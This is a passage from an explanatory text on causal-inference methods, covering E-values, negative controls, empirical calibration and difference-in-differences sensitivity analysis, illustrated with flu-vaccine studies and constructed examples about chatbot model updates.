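A result that could withstand a confounder as strong as any measured covariate is still not secure if none of the measured covariates is important. In the vitamin C study, the matching left out the stage of the disease, and the 160-day difference in average survival was wholly spurious. Zhang and Small conclude that no association, however large, is strong evidence when important causes of exposure and outcome are missing from the data.

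The same mistake is easy to make with usage data. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) benchmarks the covariates in records from a software release. For the general performance outcome, the most influential covariate was total device usage, which scored 0.023 for its link with the outcome and 0.013 for its link with the exposure, where 0 means no link. Other leading covariates, such as region, manufacturer and browser use, scored no more than 0.0013 for their link with the exposure. Few critics would have suspected that a device's manufacturer explained the result, so it helps little to show that a confounder of that strength could not explain it.

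*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) states formally that benchmarks don't limit how strong a real confounder could be unless the analyst assumes that it resembles the measured covariates. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also warns against using benchmarks to rule out confounding.

**Several confounders together.** In the constructed table above, no recorded covariate has a bias factor above 1.12. But three unmeasured confounders as strong as those covariates, independent of one another and each multiplying the risk separately, could distort the risk ratio by up to 1.11 × 1.12 × 1.08, or about 1.34. That is enough to bring the lower limit of 1.25 below 1, but not the estimate of 1.40. Multiplying the ratios first and then applying the formula gives 1.83, which exaggerates the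 possible bias in the same way as in the Swedish data.

A better check is to leave out whole groups of covariates and see how much the estimate changes. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) develops this approach, including an average over all groups of a given size. An analyst worried about three unmeasured traits can compare them with sets of three measured ones.

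Reading a covariate's strength directly from the regression output can mislead, because omitting a confounder also distorts the estimates for the covariates. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this happens even if the confounder and the covariate are unrelated, and they provide a corrected bound, which their free software calculates. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods can also give wrong answers when the covariates are correlated with the omitted variables.

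Imperfect stand-ins cause a further problem. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, constructed two studies with similar estimates and nearly identical robustness values, 83% and 84%. In both, the recorded covariate was a noisy measure of the true confounder, but in one it predicted the exposure much more strongly. If the covariate is related to the exposure only through the confounder, the bias left after adjustment is

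$$\gamma \times \text{Var}(\varepsilon) \times \frac{\beta}{V},$$

where $\gamma$ is the confounder's effect on the outcome, $\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$ is the noise in the covariate, $\beta$ is the covariate's coefficient in a regression predicting the exposure, and $V$ is the variation in the exposure that the covariate leaves unexplained. An analyst can calculate the last fraction from the data. The larger it is, the more harm the same amount of noise does.

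Dalal and colleagues argue that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more vulnerable to confounding in recent American data than in data from the early 1970s, because smoking has become more closely tied to poverty. A company that used late-night activity as a stand-in for loneliness would have the same problem if that activity strongly predicted daily use, and neither the E-value nor the robustness value would reveal it.

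### From a threshold to a probability

Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, proposes replacing the threshold with the probability that confounding exceeds it. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing how likely different amounts of confounding seemed beforehand, and updates it with the observed risk ratio. Costa divides the observed ratio by an unknown bias factor to get the true ratio. The prior for the logarithm of the bias factor is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a spread of 0.5, which Costa considers moderate, the bias factor has a 17% prior probability of exceeding 2 and a 3% prior probability of exceeding 3.

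Costa applied the method to 11 published associations. The strongest association, between industrial chemicals called PCBs and high blood pressure, had a risk ratio of 2.41 and an E-value of 4.25. The estimated probability that confounding could explain it was about 0.4%. The probability was around 50% for three associations in a study of Alzheimer's patients, which had E-values between 1.32 and 1.39.

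These probabilities are too low because the calculation uses the E-value, 4.25, as the threshold for the bias factor. The correct threshold is 2.41, since in Costa's model a bias factor of 2.41 is enough to reduce a risk ratio of 2.41 to 1. The E-value is the strength that each of the confounder's two links, to the exposure and to the outcome, would need to produce that bias factor. With the correct threshold, the prior probability for the PCB result is about 8% instead of 0.4%.

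The answer also depends heavily on the prior. Costa also tried spreads of 0.25 and 1, which give prior probabilities of 0.04% and 38% for a bias factor of at least 2.41. As Costa acknowledges, the data cannot be used to determine which spread is right, because a strong effect with little confounding and a weak effect with much confounding can produce the same risk ratio. The model also assumes that confounding always exaggerates an effect. Still, stating a prior gives critics a specific assumption to dispute. For the risk ratio of 1.14 between daily AI use and depressive symptoms, the prior probability of sufficient confounding is between about 60% and 90% with all three spreads, so that result looks fragile whichever spread is used.

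### Language models as analysts

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, tested whether language models can do this work. They gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries of four medical studies, covering 11 associations in total. The models had to calculate each E-value without being given the formula, judge whether unmeasured confounding was "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain the association, and name three potential confounders.

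ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published E-values. DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23, and it answered "possibly" every time when asked whether confounding could explain the result. The other three models mostly gave more confident verdicts for larger E-values. This improved in one respect on a published study of smoking and lung scarring, which had drawn a single reassuring conclusion about risk ratios from 1.26 to 2.13. ChatGPT and Claude judged that confounding was unlikely to explain the largest ratio but could possibly explain the smaller ones. But the critics object to basing verdicts on the size of the E-value, and Xiang and colleagues had no independent way to tell which verdicts were right.

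The lists of confounders were more useful. For the Alzheimer's study, which compared the survival of patients on different treatments, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all suggested disease severity, much the same confounder whose omission invalidated the vitamin C study. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep and stress. Xiang and colleagues judged the suggestions plausible but did not check how strongly any of them was related to treatment or survival. An analyst who used a model this way would still need to find the strength of those relationships and enter it in the bias-factor formula.

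## Using negative controls to detect hidden bias

A negative control can sometimes reveal a confounder even when nothing in the data resembles it and benchmarks are of little help. The analyst repeats the comparison with an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, or with an exposure that cannot affect the outcome. The true effect is then zero, so any association beyond chance must come from bias, which may also have distorted the main result.

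Laboratory researchers do something similar when they run an experiment without its key ingredient, to see whether something else produces the result. In 2010 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and two co-authors popularised the idea for observational studies. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, adopt the two conditions that Lipsitch's group set for a valid control:

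- There is no causal link. The exposure must not affect a negative control outcome, directly or indirectly, and a negative control exposure must not affect the outcome.
- The control comparison has the same sources of bias as the main one.

Many variables that the exposure can't affect are still poor negative controls because the suspected confounder can't affect them either. Neither chatbot use nor loneliness can make anyone left-handed, so finding the same share of left-handers among daily and occasional users wouldn't test for confounding by loneliness. Depression before the chatbot existed would be a better control. Suppose the company in the constructed example of lonely users had such data. If the same people were lonely then and loneliness had the same effect, 22% of the future daily users and 14% of the future occasional users would already have been depressed. The control ratio would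 be 1.57, the same as in the main comparison.

### Flu vaccination before the flu season

Many observational studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this finding with eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. A flu vaccine should save few lives when flu isn't circulating, so deaths outside the flu season can serve as a negative control outcome.

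| Period | Risk ratio for death, vaccinated vs unvaccinated | Risk ratio for hospitalisation with pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

The vaccine appeared to work best before the season began, when there was nothing for it to prevent. This was probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and the bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season. A reader would not have suspected this from the E-value, which is 3.0 for the risk ratio of 0.56 and 2.7 for the confidence limit.

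Adjusting for recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports a similar pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba. Apparent protection was greater before the influenza season than during it, and adjusting for factors such as age, income and existing illnesses increased it further.

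A control can also show that an adjustment has worked. According to MDedge, Michael Jackson and colleagues found in 2008 that vaccinated people seemed to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. Once the researchers adjusted for frailty and sickness, this apparent benefit almost disappeared, which gave them a reason to trust the same adjustment during the season.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* recounts some researchers' objections to this reading of the off-season results. Hak and colleagues suggested that some flu circulates in the months around the season and can contribute to deaths months after the illness. If so, the vaccine could prevent some off-season deaths, and those deaths would not be a valid control. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that vaccination is common among frail people, which counts against the idea that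 a frail, unvaccinated group explains the pattern. But when Wong and colleagues reanalysed one of the databases with a method that imitates random assignment, the off-season effects vanished.

### Building controls from usage data

Usage data contain several possible negative controls. The verdicts below are for claims that a model update reduced undesired responses, except in the last row, where the claim is that a feature harms its users.

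| Candidate control | No causal link? | Same sources of bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Distress in a new user's first message | Yes, if the person is really new | Partly: covers the user mix but not routing |
| Distress in a returning user's first message | No | Partly: covers the user mix but not routing |
| Undesired responses in topics the update did not touch | Only if the model's answers there stayed the same | Depends on how similar the topics are |
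| Use of a feature adopted only after the outcome | Yes | Only if later adopters resemble earlier ones and the outcome did not prompt them |

New users' first messages can serve as a negative control. Suppose 0.50% of them showed signs of distress before an update and 0.40% did afterwards. The updated model cannot have caused this drop, because it had not yet replied to these users. Perhaps fewer people in distress were signing up, or a revised classifier was flagging fewer messages. Either change could also affect the rate of undesired responses. The analyst should exclude people who have opened a second account, since they may have used the chatbot before. The control covers only new users, and the mix of existing users may have changed differently.

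Including returning users' first messages would provide more data, but earlier conversations with the updated model may have shaped those messages. If the model persuaded someone to see a counsellor last week, that person may open this week's conversation in a calmer state. Someone who felt brushed off may have stopped mentioning their distress. An analyst who treated the resulting drop in expressed distress as bias would subtract part of the update's real effect. An analyst can avoid this by including, for each returning user, only the message that got their first reply from the new version.

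A company might say that an update changed only how its model handles self-harm, and use undesired responses about medication doses as a negative control. But retraining a model can alter its answers on any subject. The company can check for this by having the old and new versions answer the same stored messages about medication. If graders find equal failure rates, a difference in live traffic must have another cause.

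Questions on topics closer to self-harm are more likely to go through the same routing rules and classifiers, but the update is also more likely to have changed their answers. Neither the update nor a routing rule for sensitive conversations would affect cooking questions, so they could not reveal that rule's effect.

**Later adoption of a feature.** In the constructed memory-feature example, 18% of the March adopters later showed signs of reliance, compared with 12% of their matches. Suppose the company also finds 1,000 similar people who turned memory on only in September, and that 16% of them had shown signs of reliance in the spring. Their risk ratio is 1.33 (1.07 to 1.66), even though they had not yet turned memory on. Much of the original ratio of 1.5 may therefore reflect the kind of person who wants the feature. However, some people may have turned memory on in September because they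 had become reliant in the spring, which would raise the September group's ratio without implying any bias in the March comparison.

Negative controls are also useful when language models simulate users in an experiment. The experimenter randomizes which treatment the prompt mentions, but the model may simulate a different kind of person for each treatment. For example, if the prompt mentions daily use of a companion chatbot, the simulated person might be lonelier. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) uses negative control outcomes to detect such shifts and reduces them by specifying more of the simulated person's traits.

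### Correcting an estimate with one control

Suppose that undesired responses fall to 0.35 of their old rate after an update, as OpenAI reported for two of its three areas, and that a control outcome falls to 0.80 of its old rate. Each observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by a bias. For the control, the true ratio is 1, so the bias is 0.80. If the bias in the main comparison is proportionally the same, the corrected ratio is

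$$\frac{0.35}{0.80} \approx 0.44.$$

The reduction is then 56% instead of 65%. The correction also adds the control estimate's uncertainty. If the intervals are 0.29 to 0.43 for the main outcome and 0.60 to 1.07 for the control, and the two estimates have independent sampling errors, the corrected interval runs from 0.31 to 0.62.

Equal bias is a strong assumption. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, consider it probably unrealistic in general, because the same confounder can affect two outcomes to different degrees. An analyst can vary the assumption instead of relying on it:

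| Bias in the main comparison, relative to the control (log scale) | Bias factor | Corrected ratio (constructed data) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Half as strong | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Equal | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Twice as strong | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 4.7 times as strong | 0.35 | 1.00 |

To explain the entire reduction, the bias would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the main comparison as in the control.

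The correction also depends on whether the bias is assumed to be additive or proportional. Suppose the rate of undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5% after the update, while the control rate fell from 5% to 4%. If the bias is the same in percentage points for both, undesired responses would have fallen by 1 point without the update, to 9%, and the corrected ratio is 3.5/9, or 0.39. If the bias is proportional, they would have fallen by a fifth, to 8%, and the corrected ratio is 3.5/8, or 0.44.

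The assumption fails badly in the flu data. Dividing the risk ratio for death during the season, 0.56, by the 0.39 from before it gives 1.44, as if the vaccine increased deaths by 44%. Dividing by the 0.74 from after the season gives 0.76, as if the vaccine prevented about a quarter of deaths. The bias was evidently shrinking over time, so neither the earlier nor the later ratio is a correct measure of the bias during the season.

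Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed a method that does not need equal bias or even similar scales. Let $Y$ be a person's depression score, $A$ their exposure (1 or 0) and $\theta$ the effect of exposure, which must be the same for everyone. Without the exposure, the person's score would have been $Y - \theta A$. The method assumes that this hypothetical score captures all the confounding between the exposure and a control outcome $N$, so that on average

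$$N = \beta_0 + \beta_2 (Y - \theta A) = \beta_0 - \beta_2\theta A + \beta_2 Y.$$

A regression of $N$ on $A$ and $Y$ therefore gives a coefficient of $-\beta_2\theta$ for exposure and $\beta_2$ for the score. Dividing the exposure coefficient by the score coefficient and reversing the sign gives $\theta$. For example, coefficients of −0.06 and 0.20 give an effect of 0.3 points. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this estimate is biased if the effect varies between people or if the outcome contains ordinary measurement error, as scores from any short depression questionnaire do.

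### Calibrating with many controls

Results from only a few negative controls can be hard to interpret. In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) cite a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that used broken arms, concussion and tonsillectomy as negative control exposures. Two of the three were statistically significantly associated with multiple sclerosis. A reader could dismiss the whole study, trust only associations larger than those of the controls, or attribute the two results to chance.

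Their alternative, called empirical calibration, uses dozens of controls to estimate how large the bias in a given kind of analysis tends to be. The analyst runs the same analysis on every control and fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the resulting ratios. The curve has a mean $m$ and a spread $s$, which is the standard deviation of the bias after allowing for each control's sampling error. The test of the main result then becomes

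$$z = \frac{\ln RR - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + SE^2}},$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of $\ln RR$. The usual test assumes that $m$ and $s$ are both zero.

Suppose a company runs 30 controls and finds a mean log ratio of −0.10 and a spread of 0.15. Its main estimate is a risk ratio of 0.70, which has a logarithm of −0.357, with a standard error of 0.05. The usual test gives

$$z = \frac{-0.357}{0.05} \approx -7.1,$$

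and the calibrated one gives

$$z = \frac{-0.357 + 0.10}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx -1.6.$$

The p-value rises from about one in a trillion to 0.10. If the bias does not depend on the size of the true effect, the calibrated estimate is 0.77, and the interval widens from 0.63–0.77 to 0.57–1.05. Unlimited data would reduce $SE$ but not $s$, so $z$ would still only reach −1.7.

OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of p-values*, a guide to free software from a network of health researchers, describes an analysis of insurance claims that linked the antidepressant sertraline to stomach and bowel bleeding. The risk ratio was 2.08, and the software rounded the p-value to zero. But the same analysis linked bleeding to many drugs that nobody believes cause it. Their mean log ratio was 0.79, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2.2. After calibration, the p-value for sertraline was 0.84.

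Schuemie and colleagues tested calibration by repeating published studies with about 50 control outcomes each. Two of the studies compared the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin, and ingrowing nails were among the controls. Only 47% of the controls' 95% intervals included 1 with no adjustment for confounders, compared with 88% with matching on propensity scores. Calibration raised these figures to 98% and 94%.

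Extending the method to confidence intervals requires outcomes with known effects. The researchers created these by adding simulated cases to the control outcomes until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. The artificial outcomes retain only measured confounding, so the calibrated intervals may still be too narrow. Schuemie and colleagues found that about 30 controls would probably have worked nearly as well as 50.

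*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) simulated several kinds of bias in datasets of 50,000 people. Calibration made intervals more likely to contain the true effect in most cases, and it worked best against unmeasured confounding. It was less reliable at moving the estimate closer to the truth. The choice of controls mattered a great deal, although even unsuitable ones improved the intervals slightly.

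Calibration assumes that the bias in the main comparison comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, although each control need not share every bias with the main comparison. A company might use 30 everyday topics that an update did not touch as controls. If a new routing rule applied only to sensitive conversations, none of these controls would reflect the rule and calibration would miss its effect. Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, so Bots and colleagues advise comparing the calibrated results with the original ones.

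### Removing bias with one control of each kind

A negative control outcome shows that a confounder is present, but not how strongly it affects the main outcome relative to the control outcome. Adding a negative control exposure can provide an estimate of this relative strength.

Suppose a company wants to know whether daily chatbot use raises depression scores, and loneliness is the unmeasured confounder. The control outcome is a distress score for the first message each person ever sent. The control exposure is whether the person turned on a voice feature some time after completing the depression survey. Two regressions, each including both daily use and later adoption of the voice feature, give these differences:

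| Constructed data | Daily vs occasional users | Later adopters of voice vs others |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Distress in first-ever message | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Later adoption of the voice feature can't have caused either earlier depression or distress in a first message. If loneliness explains both differences in the right-hand column, it raises depression scores by 0.9/0.3, or 3, points for each point it adds to distress in a first message. Daily use can't have caused distress in a first message either, so the 0.4-point difference must also come from loneliness, which would then add 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, points to depression scores. Subtracting this from the 1.5-point difference in depression leaves an effect of 0.3 points. Assuming equal bias in both outcomes would have left 1.5 − 0.4, or 1.1, points.

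Statisticians call the link between the confounder's effects on the two outcomes a confounding bridge. The simple arithmetic above works when all the relationships are straight lines, and more general versions exist. All of them rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Among equally lonely people, daily use is unrelated to any other cause of depression, so loneliness is the only confounding left to remove.
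- Among equally lonely people, later adoption of the voice feature is unrelated to depression and to distress in first messages. This fails if depressed people turn on the voice feature because they are depressed.
- Among equally lonely people, daily use is unrelated to distress in first messages.
- Both controls carry enough information about the confounder. For categorical variables, each control needs at least as many categories as the confounder, so a yes-or-no control could not represent three levels of loneliness.

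The result is also unstable when the controls are only weakly related to each other. If the difference in first-message distress between later adopters and others were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the exchange rate would be 4.5 and the estimated effect would be −0.3 points, which would make the chatbot look beneficial. Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated several violations of the assumptions and found that the method can leave considerably more bias than ignoring the confounding.

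Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, adapt the method to studies where the main worry is that some people seek medical care more readily than others. For flu vaccines, they suggest using last year's flu vaccine or a tetanus vaccine as the control exposure. Neither protects against this year's flu, but people who readily seek care are more likely to have had them.

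In conversation data, an analyst may be able to build both controls from text. *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) does this with zero-shot classifiers, which label text without training on labelled examples of the task. One classifier could estimate loneliness from some of a person's early messages, and another could estimate it from different messages. If both classifiers used the same messages, they might make the same mistakes, and the two controls would then be related for reasons other than loneliness.

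### Planning and interpreting the analysis

Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. In 43.5% of them, the researchers did not specify what type of bias they were trying to address, and in only 4.3% did they explain why the control should share its bias with the main comparison. The guidance therefore asks researchers to settle these points in advance and includes a reporting checklist. For a model update, a plan that follows the guidance might look like this:

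| What to specify in advance | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| The bias and its expected direction | Fewer people in severe distress use the chatbot after the update, which exaggerates the improvement |
| Why there is no causal link | The control is distress in new users' first messages, which come before any reply |
| Why the control shares the bias | News coverage and the time of year affect both new and existing users |
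| How closely the biases must match | Same direction and roughly the same proportional size |
| What counts as a null result | The 95% interval for the control ratio lies entirely between 0.70 and 1.43 |
| Whether there are enough data | At least 25,000 first messages from each period |

The lower limit of 0.70 comes from the main result. If undesired responses fell to 0.35 times their old rate, and bias alone would have lowered that rate to no less than 0.70 times its old value, the update still at least halved it. The upper limit is 1/0.70. If 0.5% of first messages show distress and nothing has changed, 25,000 messages from each period give about an 80% chance that the interval's lower end will be above 0.70.

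Setting the range in advance prevents analysts from treating a control result that is not statistically significant as evidence of no bias, which they often do. The control ratio of 0.80 is not statistically significant, but its interval, from 0.60 to 1.07, includes values well below 0.70, so the result is inconclusive.

Even a precise null result cannot rule out confounding. The control may lack a confounder that affects the main comparison. Routing, for example, does not confound the comparison of first messages. A confounder may also affect the control weakly and the main outcome strongly. Biases can also cancel. If 20% fewer newcomers are in distress but a revised classifier flags 25% more messages, the control ratio is 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. Both changes could still bias the main comparison in the update's favour by making the average flagged conversation milder.

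A control that does show an association is also hard to interpret, because confounding is only one possible cause. Errors in measurement, missing data, the way people entered the sample or an unexpected causal link could also produce the association. So could chance, since about one in twenty unbiased controls will be statistically significant at the 5% level. Further checks can narrow down the cause. For example, if the drop in distressed first messages disappears when the company runs one fixed classifier on both periods, a change in the classifier caused the drop.

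Several controls can also disagree. If some are biased upwards and others downwards, averaging them might suggest no overall bias, so Bots and colleagues mention ranking controls in advance by how well they meet the two conditions as an option.

Negative controls are often poor at detecting biases that shrink an association towards zero, such as random labelling errors, because an effect that is already zero cannot shrink. This matters most for a claim that a feature does no harm. For this situation, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are comparisons where the true effect is known and is not zero. For example, if a randomised test has shown that a feature makes conversations longer, an observational analysis of the same feature should also find that effect.

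## Testing before-and-after claims about a model release

Comparing the same users before and after a release removes the effects of lasting differences between them. For example, if loneliness affects people's conversations equally in both periods, its effect cancels when the analyst subtracts one period from the other. The comparison does not remove the effects of news, holidays or other product changes that fall between the two periods.

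### A group that gets the release later

Suppose a company releases an update in one region on 1 October and in a second region on 1 November, and a classifier flags conversations that contain an undesired response.

| Constructed data: flagged conversations per 10,000 | Last week of September | First week of October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region (has the update in October) | 12.0 | 9.4 | −2.6 |
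| Second region (still waiting) | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.0 |

The second region shows what happened over the same fortnight without the update. Subtracting its change from the first region's gives a difference-in-differences estimate of −2.0. The calculation assumes that, without the update, flagged conversations in the first region would also have fallen by 0.6. This is the assumption of parallel trends. It allows lasting differences between the regions, such as the first region's much higher rate, but it fails if anything besides the update changed one region more than the other. Calling that extra change δ,

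$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect of the update} + \delta.$$

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out a second assumption, that the release had no effect before it happened. If distressed users in the first region heard about the update and saved their hardest questions for it, the September rate would be too low and the estimate would understate the improvement.

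The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The second region's rate fell by 0.6, which is 10%. If the first region's rate would also have fallen by 10% without the update, it would have reached 10.8, and the effect would be −1.4 instead of −2.0. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel in absolute terms are generally not parallel in proportional terms. The choice of scale matters most when the groups start at very different levels, as they do here.

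A third region where the model has also not yet been released can help bound the effect. Suppose its rate fell by 1.1. If the analyst can argue that the first region's rate would have fallen by between 0.6 and 1.1 without the release, the effect lies between −2.0 and −1.5.

### Why similar earlier trends are not enough

Analysts usually check parallel trends by comparing the two regions in the weeks before the release. If the regions moved together then, they probably would have continued to do so without the release, but this isn't guaranteed. Roth and colleagues give the example of boys and girls, who grow at similar rates until about age 13, when boys pull ahead. Comparing their heights before and after that age could lead an analyst to wrongly attribute the boys' extra growth to bar mitzvahs, which take place at 13.

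The check can also miss a trend that began before the update. Suppose the update does nothing, but the first region's rate has been falling relative to the second's by 0.8 a week. If each weekly change has a standard error of 0.4, a test on one earlier week detects the drift only about half the time. The drift continues in the release week, so the analyst also has about an even chance of reporting a significant effect when the update had none. In simulations based on papers in three leading economics journals, trends that the usual tests would miss half the time often produced biases as large as the estimated effects. Roth (2020), in *Pre-test with Caution*, shows that the bias can be larger among studies that pass the test than among all studies.

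### Bounding the departure from parallel trends

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a sensitivity analysis. They assume that the departure from parallel trends after the release is at most $M$ times the largest departure before it:

$$|\delta_{\text{after}}| \le M \times \max|\delta_{\text{before}}|.$$

An $M$ of 0 means exactly parallel trends after the release. An $M$ of 1 means that any departure from parallel trends after the release was no larger than the worst one in the earlier weeks. Rambachan and Roth consider 1 a natural benchmark when the periods before and after are about equally long. The analyst raises $M$ until the confidence interval first includes zero, and reports that $M$ as the breakdown value.

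In the constructed example, suppose the estimate of −2.0 has a standard error of 0.4, and the gap between the regions never changed by more than 0.3 from one week to the next before the release. A simplified interval is

$$-2.0 \pm (1.96 \times 0.4 + 0.3M).$$

| $M$ | Interval for the update's effect (constructed data) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.78 to −1.22 |
| 1 | −3.08 to −0.92 |
| 2 | −3.38 to −0.62 |
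| 4 | −3.98 to −0.02 |
| 5 | −4.28 to 0.28 |

The breakdown value is (2.0 − 0.78)/0.3, or just over 4.

This simplified calculation treats the earlier departure of 0.3 as exact, but it is also an estimate. If its standard error were also 0.4, the data would be compatible with a true earlier departure of about 1.1, and the breakdown value could be little more than 1. Rambachan and Roth's full method accounts for this uncertainty.

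The calculation also covers only the first week. The full method limits how much the departure can change between consecutive weeks, so by the fourth week it could reach 4 × 0.3$M$. If the estimate for that week were still −2.0 with the same standard error, the breakdown value would be about 1.

The free software *HonestDiD* runs the full analysis. Its worked example is the 2014 expansion, in some states, of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. With $M$ at 1, the expansion raised insurance coverage among low-income adults without children by between 1.7 and 7.2 percentage points in the first year. With $M$ at 2, the interval is −0.1 to 8.8 points, so the breakdown value is just under 2.

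A multiple of past departures is a poor limit if the regions were drifting apart steadily. In that case, Rambachan and Roth suggest extending the earlier trend in a straight line and asking how sharply it would have to bend to account for the drop. If the first region's rate had been falling by 0.3 a week relative to the second's, that trend would explain 0.3 of the drop and leave an effect of −1.7.

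In studies of job training, people's earnings dip shortly before they enrol and recover afterwards. A company could create a similar pattern by releasing an update first in the region where flagged conversations had just spiked. Some of the later fall would have happened without the update.

### When a high breakdown value misleads

The breakdown value in the example is high, at 4, because little changed in September. A departure of only 1.2 flagged conversations per 10,000, a tenth of the first region's starting rate, would still be enough to overturn the claim. A routing rule that launched in that region with the update and prevented one flagged conversation in ten would cause a departure that large.

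Roth and colleagues make the same point about economic policy. A result that withstands departures twice as large as any earlier one may be very robust in stable conditions, but not if the policy began at the start of a deep recession. The same caution applies to model releases because product launches rarely happen in stable conditions.

*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) criticises the method on related grounds. Bounds based on earlier trends can make a conclusion look highly robust even when another reasonable assumption about the trends would change it. Suppose both regions' rates had been flat for months before October, so that earlier trends don't explain the second region's fall of 0.6. If a local event caused the fall, the analyst should not subtract it, and the effect is −2.6. If the cause also reached the first region, the effect is −2.0 or −1.4, depending on whether it reduced both rates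 by the same amount or the same proportion. Data from the earlier weeks fit all three explanations equally well. *Beyond Pretrends* therefore proposes basing the sensitivity analysis on how much such estimates differ.

### Two studies of AI summaries in Google Search

Two studies have applied Rambachan and Roth's method to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. They concern web traffic and online discussion, not harmful responses.

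*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the fact that Google made AI Overviews standard for American users in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. It compares monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared 70,683 general Reddit communities with 34,329 adult ones, which Google does not allow AI Overviews to cite. It used August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the "after" period.

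| Outcome | Comparison group | Estimated effect | Result holds up to an $M$ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visits to English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia | −5.45% | 0.40 |
| Search visits to English Wikipedia | French Wikipedia | −4.82% | 0.35 |
| Daily comments on Reddit | Adult communities | +12.0% | 0.30 |
| Daily commenters on Reddit | Adult communities | +12.4% | 0.50 |

All four estimates have p-values below 0.001, but none remains significant at the benchmark of 1. This is weaker evidence against the estimates than it appears, because departures can accumulate. The Reddit estimates are averages over nearly a year, so if the analysis used monthly periods, an $M$ of 0.30 allows a departure that grows every month and averages about twice the largest earlier one.

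In the Reddit study, American users already had AI Overviews from May, so the three months before August were not free of exposure. During those months, activity in the general communities rose relative to the adult ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the American launch. If they are right, part of the effect has been counted as an earlier departure from parallel trends, which makes the breakdown values too low. Otherwise, the rise began before the feature could have caused it. The general communities showed no upward trend relative to the adult ones from January to April, before the launch in any country, which favours their explanation.

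The choice of comparison group can affect an estimate more than sampling error does. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan switched to Japanese Wikipedia and used a shorter period, their estimate of the fall roughly tripled, to 16.53%. They treat that figure as evidence only for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a very different audience.

### False release dates

An analyst can also create a negative control in time by repeating the comparison with a false, earlier release date, using only data from before the real release. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treated March and April 2024 as if AI Overviews had already launched, and found no significant change in Wikipedia traffic. But the test had only five months of earlier data, so it could have missed a modest drift.

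*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students before and after ChatGPT's release, had enough earlier data to test false release dates in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. It found no effect on retention at any of them. But in the college and high-school samples, students were already becoming slower on word problems, which AI can easily solve, relative to graph problems, which it handles less well. The gap grew by roughly 0.4% to 0.9% a quarter. This trend reversed after ChatGPT's release, so the study describes its estimates as conservative, which is true only if the trend would otherwise have continued.

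Testing a false date in an ordinary week can reveal a steady drift, but it reveals little about what happens around a launch. Dates when something else happened are more informative. Zhang and colleagues used Reddit's licensing deal with Google, a major change to Google's search rankings and Reddit's stock market flotation. Only one of the six tests was significant, and it showed fewer commenters in the general communities around the flotation, the opposite of the effect they later attributed to AI Overviews. An AI company could similarly use the date of a heavily publicised redesign that left the model unchanged.

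### Releases in several stages

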